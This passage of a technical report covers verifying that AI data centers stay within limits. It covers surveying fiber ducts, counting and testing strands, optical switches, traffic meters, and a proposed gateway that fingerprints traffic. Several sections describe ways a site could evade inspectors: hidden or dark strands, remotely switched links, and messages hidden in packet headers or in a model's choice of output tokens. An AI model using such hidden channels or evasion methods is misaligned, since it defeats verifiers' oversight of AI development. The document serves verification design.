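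The same team tested three radars for the IAEA's purposes at a site in Washington State. They buried an empty plastic pipe, 2 feet wide and 40 feet long, under 5 feet of sand. Their laboratory's prototype missed it twice, probably because a pipe full of air reflects little of the signal. Two commercial radars found it, although one showed only part of its length. A telecom duct is only a sixth as wide, and the prototype could distinguish depths only to within about 13 inches. Telecom ducts often lie closer to the surface, where inspectors could use a higher frequency that shows finer detail but doesn't reach as deep. Even so, the test gives little reason to expect radar to find every small plastic duct.

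Other results from the site show how easily radar can miss buried objects. The prototype detected a metal plate 4 feet down when its antennas were 3 or 6 inches above the ground, but not at 12 inches. A metal tape measure left on the sand kept one of the commercial radars from detecting a plastic barrel. The prototype found a concrete barrel in the first round of tests, but none of the three radars found it in later rounds, more than a year afterward. Braatz and colleagues think the concrete had by then become as moist as the soil around it. A concrete duct bank might become invisible to radar in the same way, although steel or copper inside it would still produce echoes.

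Radar is more practical along a boundary than over a whole site. The team pushed the commercial radars along lines a foot or less apart. At one-foot spacing, a square site one mile on each side would need more than 5,000 mile-long lines. Three circuits of the fence would total 12 miles, and each would pass over every duct that crosses the boundary.

Using several tools helps less than their individual detection rates would suggest, because they can miss the same ducts. Suppose that a locator and a radar each find 70 percent of hidden ducts. If their failures were unrelated, inspectors using both would miss only 9 percent. But the locator can't detect a plastic duct that holds a metal-free cable and has no tracer wire, so the chance of missing that duct remains 30 percent. Inspectors can check an unclear radar echo by asking the prover to dig a small hole there, but if the radar shows nothing,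 they won't know where to dig.

### Power, water, drainage and the roof

A survey of telecom ducts alone would leave most of a data center's openings unchecked. Fiber is thin, doesn't conduct electricity and can work in wet places, so a cable can share a route with almost any other service. Power companies, for example, run fiber along their lines to control the grid, and some cities have telecom cable in their sewers. The register should include every opening for power, water, drainage, cooling and fuel, as well as any other path across the boundary.

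Openings for power cables, drainage pipes and water pipes need different inspection methods. Nobody can safely work beside live high-voltage cable, so inspectors may have to wait for planned maintenance. Drainage pipes are easier, because sewer crews routinely inspect them by camera. A water pipe under pressure has to stay closed, but inspectors can examine the seal around it at the wall.

Inspectors should also check the roof for antennas. Commercial radio links can carry about 10 Gb/s over a few miles in good conditions, which is more than joint training needs if the exchanges are rare and compressed. Inspectors should record each antenna's type, direction and declared purpose, and follow its cable to the equipment inside.

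### How the IAEA checks a building against its design

The IAEA calls its comparable procedure design information verification. A state first uses a standard questionnaire to declare a facility's layout, its containment features, and the form, quantity, location and flow of the nuclear material inside. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the state must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build or authorizes construction. It provides more details during design, construction and commissioning, and must update the questionnaire when it plans a relevant change. The agency first examines the documents for gaps. It also draws up an essential equipment list of the equipment, systems and structures the facility needs to operate. For a data center, a similar list might include the entrance rooms, duct banks and optical line terminals.

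Inspectors then compare the building with the declaration, both during and after construction. Their methods are mostly simple. Baker lists visual observation, basic length measurements and satellite images, plus special equipment in some cases to detect changes to a room or to nearby underground rooms. The agency does this routinely. Hiroshima for Peace reports 676 such verifications between July 2021 and June 2022, in addition to 2,262 inspections.

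The timing of inspections matters because construction can cover fiber entry points. *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors* explains that inspectors visit reactor construction sites to compare components with the declared design before they become inaccessible. A conduit that crosses a foundation is visible until workers pour the concrete, and afterward inspectors need instruments to find it.

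Braatz and colleagues tested how well such instruments work on concrete walls. In standard concrete, their prototype radar located metal pipes 1.5 inches wide at depths of up to 8 inches, and pipes 3 inches wide at up to 12 inches. A commercial radar had trouble detecting anything deeper than 4 inches. Radar showed nothing in a high-density wall because its conductive stone absorbed the signal. The team also sent sound into this wall, which was 12 inches thick, and listened for the echo from its far side. A 3-inch pipe removed that echo at every depth they tried, so the method revealed the pipe's presence but produced no image of it. Inspectors don't need this equipment if they can look into the form before the concrete is poured.

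The paper on small modular reactors warns that factory-assembled components could complicate verification, because inspectors at the construction site see them only after assembly. Some data center builders also use prefabricated rooms and equipment modules. If a module arrives with finished walls and closed conduits, inspectors would have to visit the factory or open the module on site.

The IAEA also encourages designers to plan for inspections before building or modifying a facility, an approach known as safeguards by design. For fiber, this could mean bringing all cables into a few accessible rooms and leaving enough space around each opening to see what goes through it. These choices are much cheaper to make during design than after the building is running.

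### The rules for secure government rooms

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which sets American rules for rooms where staff handle especially sensitive intelligence, also deals with penetrations, although for a different purpose. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI sites that need protection from the most capable foreign governments, adapts parts of it. Under the draft, the walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area must form a continuous barrier, and openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression must preserve that barrier. The draft also requires radio shielding and bans wireless devices.

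These rules are meant to keep intruders out and secrets in. They are written for owners who share that goal, which a verifier cannot assume. An undeclared cable in a well-sealed opening could leave the barrier intact and still defeat a site cap. The draft does make joint training between distant sites harder. It allows encrypted links between facilities, but systems with direct access to a protected model must stay within one facility, behind a physical limit on outgoing data, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under this rule. However, the limit is meant to prevent theft and the owner would enforce it, so a verifier would still need its own evidence.

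A site that follows these rules might still be easier to survey, because its protected area has a defined edge and inspectors could examine the inner face of the barrier one opening at a time. They could also compare the declaration with the records the owner keeps for security approval. But the same rules would make it harder for foreign inspectors to get inside.

### New sites and old campuses

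The survey should work best at a new site where inspectors arrive while the trenches are open. They can count the ducts before crews cover them and photograph every opening before workers finish the walls. The register is then based on what they saw, with the prover's drawings as a second source. An agreement could require the prover to give notice before it fills a trench or pours a foundation. Crews can dig, lay pipe and fill in a trench within days, so inspectors would have to live nearby or the builder would have to wait for them. Inspectors would also need to see later construction, because one new trench could make the register incomplete.

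Inspection provides much weaker evidence at an old campus. Previous owners may have left ducts that no drawing shows, and companies can repurpose cable that has been in the ground for years, as Microsoft did for its AI network. Inspectors may find many undeclared pipes with innocent explanations and still miss one that carries undeclared fiber. If they find no such fiber, they can honestly report only that they found none using particular tools in particular soil, not that none exists.

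If an agreement allows it, inspectors could draw a tighter boundary by keeping the register at the outer shell of the AI halls instead of at the fence. Unknown ducts under the parking lot would then matter only if they led into a hall. The floor would be the hardest part to check, because equipment covers much of it and a conduit can come up through the slab.

An agreement could also make an open, undeclared duct a violation in itself, so that inspectors wouldn't have to find a cable in it. Baker describes how American and Soviet monitors watched the perimeters of missile assembly plants. The rules banned open underground passages out of the plants and made blocked ones subject to examination. A similar rule could apply to ducts, although a fiber needs a far smaller passage than a missile does. The prover would have to block or remove every duct it didn't need and declare the rest.

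## Counting and tracing fibers in the meet-me room

The register of openings tells inspectors which cables enter the building. They can then account for every strand in those cables, much as nuclear inspectors, according to Baker, regularly measure material on site to check a state's declared accounts. For fiber, the account is a balance:

strands entering = strands ending on panels + strands passing through to another place + strands left unconnected in splice cases

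The balance has to hold for each cable separately, because a surplus in one cable could otherwise cancel a shortage in another.

Take a cable whose jacket gives a count of 864 strands. Makers usually divide such a cable into 72 groups of 12 and color the groups and strands in a standard order so that crews can tell them apart. Suppose the prover declares where all 864 strands go, and inspectors then count them:

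| Where the strands go | Declared | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Panels in the meet-me room | 432 | 432 |
| Through to a second hall | 288 | 288 |
| Unconnected in a splice case | 144 | 132 |
| Total | 864 | 852 |

The 12 missing strands make up exactly one group, which the inspectors can identify from the color order. They might find that a crew damaged it, cut it short and tucked it behind a tray, or that it joins a thin indoor cable that isn't on any of the drawings. If they can't find it, they should count the groups where the crew stripped the jacket, because the printed number could be wrong.

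The strand count can add up even if inspectors have missed a connection. Suppose all 144 spare strands are in the splice case, but a technician has joined four of them to an unlisted cable. An inspector who counts the strands in the coil will record 144 as unconnected, and the total will still come to 864. An unconnected strand has a loose end, so inspectors should ask to see 144 loose ends.

The balance also covers only the cables that inspectors know about. Similarly, the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, as Baker notes.

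At the panel, inspectors need to count strands rather than ports. An ordinary duplex port holds two strands, but high-density panels use connectors that hold many more. Cisco's *High-Density Fiber Patch Panel, Simplex, MPO, and Breakout Cables Portfolio Data Sheet* lists cables with a 12-strand connector, the MPO12, at one end and either four duplex connectors or one at the other. Thirty-six MPO12 connectors could hold all 432 strands that end in the room. Four duplex connectors use only eight strands, so if every MPO12 had a four-duplex cable attached, inspectors who counted duplex ports would find 288 strands and miss the other 144. Those 144 may be idle, but a technician could reach them by attaching a different cable.

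Inspectors also need to see both sides of a panel. PacketFabric, a network company, connects cable to the rear of all its panels in advance, and its *Cross Connect Frequently Asked Questions* warns that data center technicians sometimes see this cable and wrongly conclude that a port is in use. An inspector who looks only at the front could wrongly conclude that a port with no cord in it has no fiber behind it, when a strand may run from the back of that port to the street.

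### Orders, letters and labels

The site's records should show what each port connects to. In a colocation building, a customer who wants a cross-connect to a carrier or another tenant first gets a letter of authorization from that party. According to PacketFabric, the letter shows the data center that the customer has permission to connect, and specifies the port and cable type. The customer then chooses the port at its own end. Equinix's *Order Cross Connects with a Letter of Authorization (LOA)*, a guide from a large colocation company, explains how customers select a cage, cabinet, patch panel and port before a technician does the work. Technicians commonly label each end of the cable with both port numbers.

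None of these records proves where the cable goes today. The letter gives permission, the order requests work, and the label shows what someone believed at the time. *LOA-CFA*, from the stock exchange operator Cboe, describes a letter that assigns a particular cage, cabinet, panel and pair of ports. Other letters let the technician choose. *Letter of Agency / Circuit Facility Assignment*, a blank form from the American carrier Charter Communications, offers "first available" as an alternative to a port number and also authorizes later rearrangement and removal.

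Cables can also stay in place after their orders end. PacketFabric tells customers that a port may be occupied because nobody removed the previous cross-connect. A new cable may be untested, since Equinix charges extra to confirm that light passes through it in both directions.

Records from several parties are harder to falsify than records from one. Lumen's *Third‑party cross connect* describes cases in which the carrier issues the letter but the customer orders the connection from the building operator. The carrier, customer and building operator then each hold part of the record, and inspectors could compare the parts if the agreement protected the confidentiality of other tenants' connections. On a single-owner campus, the prover writes all the records. Even where a building operator confirms the order, inspectors should treat the stated route as the prover's claim until they have traced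 the cord.

Some cross-connects never appear in a landlord's records because they are outside the building. *A stroll down Meet-me Street*, an article in the trade magazine DCD, describes a system in the Boston area where carriers join their cables in more than a dozen concrete vaults under the streets. In an example from Towardex, which built the system, a customer would pay a data center $30,100 a month for 86 cross-connects at $350 each, but about $1,475 a year to run a 288-strand cable, enough for 144 connections, through the vaults. A strand that leaves an AI site marked "to carrier" could therefore connect to another site's strand under the street, and neither site's landlord would have a record of it.

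To trace a cord by hand, an inspector follows it through the cable trays from one port to the other and compares both ports with the record. This is practical for a few dozen cords. In a bundle of several hundred, one cord is hard to follow by eye and pulling on it may disturb the others, so inspectors would need to send light through it instead.

### Testing strands with light

The simplest tool is a visual fault light, a small red laser that a technician plugs into one end of a strand. If red light comes out at the expected port, both ends belong to the same strand. The Fiber Optic Association's *Visual Tracing And Fault Location* gives a typical range of 3 to 5 kilometers, more than enough inside a building. The light usually shows through the yellow jacket of the cords that long-distance equipment uses, but not through black or gray jackets or most cables with several strands. The strand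 has to be out of service because the technician must unplug the equipment at its end to connect the laser.

Inspectors could use a clip-on detector on a live strand. Grozdanovic explains in *Fiber Identifier* that the detector bends the fiber so that a little light escapes, and sensors on either side of the bend show whether there is a signal and which way it travels. The detector can also pick one strand out of a bundle. A colleague sends a light flickering 2,000 times a second through the strand, and the detector recognizes the flicker, even far from the source.

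Makers sell these detectors as safe for live traffic, but clipping one onto a fiber might cause a link to fail if it is already near its power limit. AFL's *OFI-200 Optical Fiber Identifier* (2020) describes the loss as too small to affect the signal, yet lists a typical loss of 2.5 decibels, or about 44 percent of the light, at 1550 nanometers. That wavelength is in the band that long-distance links commonly use. Most links have enough spare power to tolerate this loss, but the operator should check the margin before inspectors attach a detector.

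A reading of "no signal" doesn't prove that a strand is dark. At 1550 nm, the AFL detector needs about 16 times as much light to detect traffic in a strand with a 3-millimeter jacket as in one with only its thin coating. The prover could also switch off a transmitter before the inspectors arrive. If the detector finds traffic, it doesn't show how many wavelength channels there are or how much data they carry.

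A power meter measures the light more accurately, to within 0.3 dB (about 7 percent) or better for the models in Grozdanovic's article, but someone has to unplug the link to use it. With a test light at one end and the meter at the other, technicians can also measure how much light the strand loses. An unexplained loss of about 3 dB, or half the light, could mean that a splitter is sending the other half down a second strand. Inspectors should look for the cause of such a loss, because the strand balance assumes that each strand goes to one place.

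Measuring the loss in this way requires access to both ends of the strand. An optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR) needs only one. It sends short pulses of laser light into the strand and times the light that comes back. Leclerc and Racine, of the test equipment maker EXFO, give the formula for the distance *d* to the point that returned the light:

*d* = *c* · *t* / (2*n*)

Here *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, *t* is the time for the round trip, and *n* is the refractive index, which tells how many times slower light travels in the glass. The 2 is there because the light goes out and back. Corning, a fiber manufacturer, gives an index of about 1.468 for one of its fibers. If an echo arrives after 100 microseconds,

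*d* = (299,792 km/s × 0.0001 s) / (2 × 1.468) ≈ 10.2 km

or about 6.3 miles. If the label on that port names a hall half a mile away, the strand does not end where the prover says it does. The cable is slightly shorter than the measured distance because, according to the Fiber Optic Association's *Optical Time Domain Reflectometer (OTDR)*, it contains about 1 percent more fiber than its own length.

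The OTDR plots the returning light against distance on a graph called a trace. The glass scatters a little light back along its whole length, so the line slopes steadily downward. A splice usually appears as a small step and a connector as a step with a sharp peak. At a break or the end of the strand, the line drops into random noise. Inspectors can compare the splices and connectors with the drawings and see whether the strand runs a few hundred feet or many miles.

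Traces can also mislead. The Fiber Optic Association warns that a good splice may lose too little light to show up on a trace. Two joints appear as one if they are closer together than the pulse can separate. By the formula, a 1-microsecond pulse blurs together everything within about 100 meters. A shorter pulse shows more detail but doesn't reach as far. The outgoing pulse also prevents the instrument from measuring the first stretch of fiber, so technicians add a spare length in front of the strand. Light that bounces between connectors can create false echoes, or ghosts. The association describes a technician who mistook a ghost at 80 meters for the far end of a 40-meter cable and thought the cable was broken in the middle.

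A trace doesn't show who is at the far end of a strand. A strand 50 miles long might end at an office, an unused port or an amplifier on the way to another AI site. Amplifiers on long routes usually contain parts that let light through in only one direction, so an ordinary OTDR can't measure beyond the first one. If the amplifiers are 50 miles apart, a typical spacing, a test from one end of a 700-mile route covers about 7 percent of it.

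Inspectors should make the measurements themselves because technicians have been known to fake them. *Duplicate OTDR measurement detection* (Perron, 2021), an EXFO patent, describes the temptation to test one good strand repeatedly and file the results under different strand numbers. To look for such duplicates, Perron's software compares the fine pattern of scattered light in each file, which depends on random variations in the glass. Two files with nearly the same pattern probably came from the same strand. The pattern drifts as the temperature of the instrument's laser changes, so the comparison works best on tests made close together in time and would be a poor way to recognize a strand on a later visit.

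Other fakes don't involve a fiber. The Fiber Optic Association's *Fake OTDR Traces?* (2023) describes how a technician doubted a set of test files, and specialists at an equipment maker concluded that a simulator had produced them. The noise was too regular, and the distances and number of measurements were suspiciously round, though a more careful forger could avoid those mistakes.

An ordinary OTDR can interrupt service on a lit strand. VIAVI's *Maintenance and Troubleshooting of a PON Network with an OTDR*, written mainly for home broadband networks, explains that test light at 1310 or 1550 nm interferes with the traffic, and that the traffic can make the trace unreadable. Special instruments avoid both problems by testing at 1625 or 1650 nm. Lightwave's *In-Service OTDR Monitoring and Mitigating the Effects of Raman Scattering* adds that the link needs a filter to combine the test light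 with the traffic and keep the test light out of the site's receivers. Technicians would normally have to interrupt the link once to install the filter, which could later be used for continuous monitoring.

Some risk remains even with the filter. Broadband Library's *In-Service OTDR in Access Networks* warns that powerful test pulses can take energy from the traffic as both pass through the glass, an effect called Raman scattering. Inspectors could test dark strands freely, but on lit strands they should use the clip-on detector unless the operator has installed filters or can schedule an outage.

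### Why a small sample is not enough

At two minutes per strand, one crew would need about 29 hours to test an 864-strand cable, so inspectors might prefer to check a random sample. Suppose the records are wrong about 4 of the 864 strands and the inspectors check 100. They miss the problem only if all four are among the 764 strands they leave out. The chance that the first is among them is 764/864. If it is, the chance for the second is 763/863, and so on. The chance of missing all four is

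764/864 × 763/863 × 762/862 × 761/861 ≈ 0.61

The inspectors therefore have about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one wrong record. To raise that to 95 percent, they would have to check 455 strands, more than half the cable. The same calculation gives these sample sizes for other cases:

| Wrong records | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 4 of 864 strands | 455 |
| 2 of 864 strands | 671 |
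| 1 of 864 strands | 821 |
| 1,000 of 100,000 chips | about 300 |

Sampling works much better for chips, because a violation large enough to matter involves many chips, and a small random sample will probably include at least one of them. With fiber, the violation may be a single strand. Inspectors would have to check 821 of the 864 strands to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well check them all.

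The calculation also assumes that every check exposes a false record. If a check misses a false record one time in five, even inspecting every strand gives only an 80 percent chance of finding a false record when there is just one. Inspectors therefore need to check every strand carefully.

A complete set of photographs would suit fiber better than a small sample. Inspectors photograph every splice tray and both sides of every panel, close enough to read the labels and see which ports have cords. If the 864 strands fill 72 trays of 12 splices each and six panels of 144 strands each, the inspectors need 84 photographs, one per tray and two per panel. They can then compare every port with the records away from the racks.

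Photographs don't show where a strand leads, so inspectors would still need to test some strands. They should begin with every strand that doesn't match its record, then test every strand the prover declares dark, spare or internal. A prover hiding a link between sites would have good reason to describe it in one of those ways. The dark and spare strands are also the easiest to test, because they should have no traffic to interrupt.

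### Automated panels and optical switches

A census can become out of date within seconds if the site has equipment that changes connections by remote control. In an automated patch panel, a robot moves the fibers instead of a technician. *Overcoming Barriers to Automating Fiber Transport Networks* (2023), from Telescent, which makes these machines, describes a robot that picks up the end of a fiber and weaves it between the others to a new port. One system can have more than 1,000 duplex ports. A smaller machine, with up to 102 duplex connections, takes 15 seconds to make a connection, according to Tripp Lite's *New Mini Robotic Fiber Panel Systems* (2020).

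These machines are already in commercial use. The US Department of Energy's Office of Science (2019) counted Telescent panels in 15 large data centers, and Panel Builder US has since reported on a denser model that Telescent markets for AI clusters.

An optical circuit switch redirects light between ports without moving any cords, so photographs of the switch before and after a change would look the same. Some designs steer the beam with tiny tilting mirrors and can switch in thousandths of a second. Telescent's *Why Automate Your Fiber Optic Infrastructure* puts the limit for mirror-based and similar switches at a few hundred ports per system, although Telescent sells a competing product.

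A prover could use such a switch to join two sites only while they exchange data. In the trillion-parameter example, one 400 Gb/s channel can send a full set of corrections in 40 seconds. If the sites exchange data every few hours, the operator could connect them, send the corrections and disconnect them within minutes. On a manual panel, a technician would have to plug in and remove a cord each time, and coworkers or cameras might notice.

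To account for an automated panel or optical switch, inspectors would need its current list of connections and a dated log of every change since their last visit. The prover's software produces both, so inspectors should ask the operator to pause all changes while they check the list by sending test light through the device. They could also request a harmless change and see whether the log records it correctly. A correct entry would show that the log works during the visit, but the prover could still have deleted earlier entries.

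Telescent's *Exceptional Customer Service* (2022) explains that some robotic panels can have built-in power meters and OTDRs, which operators can use to test any fiber on demand. These instruments would save inspectors a lot of time, but the prover controls them, so inspectors would need to repeat some tests with their own equipment.

Judging a switch by what it could connect is safer than judging it by what it connects on the day of the visit. If an outgoing strand and the training network both lead to the same switch, inspectors should treat them as connected, even if the list shows no connection. Inspectors also have to follow any cords from one switch to the next, since two switches in a row could make a connection that neither could make alone.

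An agreement could avoid most of this work by banning remotely controlled switches between the fiber entrance and the optical line terminal. The operator could still use them inside the halls, but someone would have to move a cord at a manual panel to change any outgoing strand.

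## Optical line terminals and traffic meters

Once inspectors know where each strand ends, they can examine the equipment that lights it. The strand count caps what the site could send if the prover bought more equipment, while the installed equipment determines what it can send now. There is little about this equipment in AI verification papers, so the figures here for terminals, plug-in optics and spectrum measurements are typical telecom values.

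### Inside the terminal

An optical line terminal usually fills one or more shelves in a rack, and each shelf has slots for removable cards. The router sends ordinary Ethernet traffic over a short fiber cord to a card called a transponder. The transponder converts the light into an electrical signal that drives a second laser, tuned to one exact color. The transponder's ports toward the router are called client ports, and those toward the long-distance fiber are called line ports.

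A multiplexer merges the colors from all the transponders onto one strand. One amplifier boosts the combined light before it leaves, and another boosts the weak light arriving from the far end. Most amplifiers divert about 1 percent of the light to a monitor port on the front panel, where a technician can connect an instrument without interrupting service.

Most terminals also send a supervisory channel, which operators use to control the amplifiers along the route. It typically lies just outside the main band, near 1510 nanometers (nm), and carries between about 100 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s. Inspectors have reason to check even this small channel. The most heavily compressed exchange in the trillion-parameter example needs only about 110 Mb/s, so a fast supervisory channel could carry it if the prover found a way to feed other data in.

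### Calculating installed capacity

To calculate the installed capacity, an inspector reads the part number on each card, looks up the maker's specifications and adds up the line ports:

*C* = *n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of line ports of one type and *r* is the highest rate of that type. Client ports don't count, because they carry the same data on its way to the line ports. This invented shelf has eight slots:

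| Slots | Contents | Line ports | Current setting per port | Hardware maximum per port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Four older cards | 8 | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| 5 | One newer card | 2 | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| 6 to 8 | Empty, but accept the newer card | 6 if filled | None | 800 Gb/s |

As configured, the shelf sends 4 Tb/s in each direction. The installed hardware could send 4.8 Tb/s, and filling the empty slots would raise the total to 9.6 Tb/s. A technician can insert a card in minutes, so an agreement should specify which of these totals it limits.

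The difference between the first two totals comes from software. Operators can set many modern transponders to different rates, trading speed for distance. Some makers also ship cards with part of their capacity locked and sell a license key to unlock it. Either change can double the rate without altering the card or its label. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using the hardware maximum, but that overstates capacity on a long route, because the highest rates often work only over a few hundred miles.

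Part numbers can also be wrong. A prover could put an old label on a new card or rewrite the memory chip that stores the card's electronic identity. Resellers routinely rewrite such chips in plug-in optics so that one maker's module will work in another maker's router.

### Long-distance optics inside a router

Some sites have no separate transponder to inspect. Since about 2020, manufacturers have sold transponders small enough to plug into a router port. The 400ZR standard covers modules about the size of a pack of gum that send 400 Gb/s up to about 75 miles with amplifiers. A newer standard, 800ZR, doubles the rate, and related modules sold as ZR+ can reach several hundred miles. Up to about 25 miles, a 400ZR module may need no amplifier. The prover could then run a cord straight from the patch panel to the router, and nothing in the room would look like a line terminal.

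The same ports accept short-range modules, so the router's model number doesn't show which ports can reach another site. A common router less than two inches high has 32 ports of 400 Gb/s each, or 12.8 Tb/s in total. Inspectors should treat an empty port like an empty slot in a terminal and ask about spare modules, because swapping a module takes less than a minute.

Inspectors can check a working module by measuring the wavelength of its light. For the type of fiber used in long links, Cankaya gives typical ranges of 10 to 40 kilometers at 1310 nm and 40 to 120 kilometers or more at 1550 nm. A detector that separates the two wavelengths would therefore identify most long-distance modules, even if they were mislabeled. It would not rule out a link to a nearby site, because a 1310 nm module can reach up to about 40 kilometers (25 miles).

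### Measuring the spectrum

To avoid relying on labels, inspectors could connect their own optical spectrum analyzer to the monitor port. The instrument plots the light's power at each wavelength, so every channel appears as a hump. Common models can distinguish features 12.5 GHz apart, which is more than enough to separate channels spaced at 75 GHz. If the terminal has ten line ports and the plot shows twelve channels, two of them come from equipment the inspectors haven't found.

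The width of a hump gives a rough idea of the channel's data rate. Long-distance equipment changes the strength and phase of the light billions of times a second, and each change sends one symbol. The width in gigahertz is roughly equal to the number of symbols per second in billions, *S*. The data rate in gigabits per second is then about

*R* = 2 × *S* × *m* × *e*

where *m* is the number of bits in each symbol and *e* is the share left for data after error correction, often about 0.84. The 2 is there because the equipment sends separate data on two orientations of the light wave.

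A channel 60 GHz wide carries about 200 Gb/s at two bits per symbol, 400 Gb/s at four and 600 Gb/s at six. The plot looks nearly the same at all three rates, so inspectors should assume the highest rate that the equipment and distance allow. They would still notice most 800 Gb/s channels declared as 400 Gb/s, because these are about twice as wide as real 400 Gb/s channels.

A spectrum can also include channels that carry no data. Operators often fill unused parts of the band with noise to keep the amplifiers steady when data channels are added or removed. This noise can look much like a data channel on the plot, so a prover could claim that a working channel is filler. Inspectors could ask the operator to switch off the noise source and see which channels remain on the plot.

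The monitor port shows only the light at its own position in the equipment, so an analyzer connected to it won't detect the supervisory channel or a 1310 nm signal if either joins the strand after the amplifier. Inspectors should also measure the outgoing strand beyond the last component, and scan from about 1260 to 1625 nm instead of only the usual band. Measuring at that point requires a short outage or a splitter already in the line.

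Even with a complete spectrum, the analyzer can only help establish how much data a site could send, not how much it does send. A link sends light continuously, even when it has no data to carry, because the receiver needs a steady signal to stay synchronized. When there are no packets to send, the equipment sends filler patterns, which it scrambles so that they look like data. A 400 Gb/s channel with no traffic therefore has the same spectrum as one carrying 16 Gb/s of training corrections.

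### The operator's own readings

The operator's management system records use. Routers count the bytes through each port, and terminals log light levels, alarms and card changes, often for months. Inspectors should ask for these records, but they are self-reports, because the prover controls the equipment and could alter the figures its software displays.

Inspectors can test a counter by asking the operator to send a file of known size and checking that the reading rises by the right amount. A correct result would show that the counter includes that file, but the software might still leave out traffic to a particular address. Comparing readings from both ends of a link helps more if someone other than the prover owns the far end, because the prover supplies both readings on a link between two of its own sites.

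### Where to put a traffic meter

The verifier could get its own record by installing a network tap on each declared link. A passive splitter is a tap made of glass fiber that diverts a fixed share of the light to a meter. It needs no power and cannot add data to the link. An active tap, or in-line device, receives the whole signal and sends it on. It can enforce a limit or remove hidden signals, but traffic stops if it fails.

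A splitter weakens the signal on the main link. If it diverts 10 percent of the light, the loss is 0.46 decibels in theory, and Cankaya allows up to 0.3 decibels more for imperfections and splices. He cites measurements showing that some links in Meta's data centers already ran with unusually weak light, and he expects even a 0.5-decibel loss to measurably raise the failure rate across many links. Diverting 5 percent weakens the signal less but gives the meter less light to read.

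Either device is easiest to install on the cord between the router and the transponder, where the signal is ordinary Ethernet. On the long-distance strand, all the channels arrive together, so the meter would need filters to separate them and a long-distance receiver for each. Some makers also use signal formats that other makers' receivers can't read. The transponder beyond the meter still belongs to the prover, and a meter on one client port would miss data that enters through another, so every client port needs either a meter or a seal.

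A router with a 400ZR module has no such cord to tap. Inspectors would have to meter the router's links to the rest of the site, which may also carry other traffic. Alternatively, the agreement could require a separate transponder for every declared inter-site link. This would cost the operator some money and take up some space, but it would give inspectors a clear place to install the meter.

### Measuring only the rate

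A rate meter counts the data that crosses a link over some interval, whatever its content. It works on encrypted traffic if it can measure the size of each packet or frame (the unit in which Ethernet sends data). Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes an in-line version at the uplink of each pod (a rack of 72 chips in its example), which would limit average traffic over an interval such as one minute.

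The reading puts an upper bound on how often two sites could have exchanged corrections. Suppose a link carried 40 terabits in each direction in one day. In the trillion-parameter example, a full set of corrections is 16 terabits, so the sites could have made at most two complete exchanges. With four-bit corrections, they could have made ten. The bound on volume is firm, but the number of exchanges it allows depends on how well the prover can compress its corrections.

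A prover could send dummy data around the clock to hide the regular bursts of a training run from a verifier that looks for them in the timing of the traffic. The dummy data would only raise the meter's reading, so it can't help the prover stay below a limit on volume.

### Fingerprinting the content

A content tap records a hash of the data instead of only its quantity. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length number. The same data always gives the same number, and with a suitable function nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same number. Ordinary checksums don't meet this standard. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on AI verification, gave two payment messages, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000, the same checksum by changing six characters of padding.

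The most detailed design is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues published in 2026. It sits just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, so it handles requests and answers in readable form. It divides the data into groups of packets, hashes the contents of each group and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fiber. The prover must keep the original data.

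Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover sends the corresponding data to a separate, secure computing facility, which checks that the data match the hashes and reruns the declared computation. If running the model on the stored requests doesn't produce the stored answers, the prover has to explain the mismatch. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

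Random checks therefore work better on traffic fingerprints than on fiber strands, because a training exchange has to take up some share of the traffic. In the example of a site with 72,000 chips, the slowest exchange needed 4 Gb/s alongside 217 Gb/s of customer output, or about 1.8 percent of the total. If each fingerprint covers the same amount of data and every false record fails the rerun, 200 random checks would have about a 97 percent chance of finding the exchange.

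### How each side checks the gateway

The gateway lets each side observe the other's components through passive splitters, so the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. It is designed this way because, according to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, even a simple tap needs a complex processor to turn light into bits, and three decades of work on nuclear arms control have produced no accepted way to prove such electronics free of vulnerabilities.

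The verifier relies on its own hash processor, which handles the readable traffic inside the device. The prover has a splitter on the only fiber from that processor to the verifier, so the prover receives a copy of every hash and can recompute each one from its own records to confirm that nothing else went out. The prover also controls a component that sends the hashes at fixed times, so the processor can't signal the verifier by varying their timing. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this component hasn't altered the hashes.

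The prover might hide messages in packet headers, which carry addressing information. An outside computer normally chooses a port number for each connection. If it chose between port 5000 and port 5001 a thousand times a second, it could send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones that both sides help generate. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

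These measures don't remove messages hidden in the answers. Several next words are often plausible, and a prover could encode a message in which one the model outputs. Rerunning the model exposes most changes to its output, but the check has to allow for small rounding differences between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. At a site with 200,000 chips all serving customers, that adds up to about 40 Mb/s, enough to send a 1 TB model in less than three days.

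This leak might be just large enough for joint training. If half the chips served customers and the other half trained, the hidden channel would carry about 20 Mb/s. If corrections were compressed 146-fold, as in the 72-billion-parameter run over ordinary internet connections, the two sites could exchange a trillion-parameter model's corrections about every 550 steps. Nobody appears to have tried training a model that large under such conditions. Cankaya and colleagues expect the leak to shrink as developers make model outputs exactly repeatable.

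### What engineers have built and tested

No one has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues tested packet-header rewriting in a software simulation that handled about 39 Mb/s, far below the 100 Gb/s of a typical edge link. They note that most of the parts already exist, including devices that rewrite headers at 100 Gb/s and commercial taps that stock exchanges use to timestamp trades. They expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device, and specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

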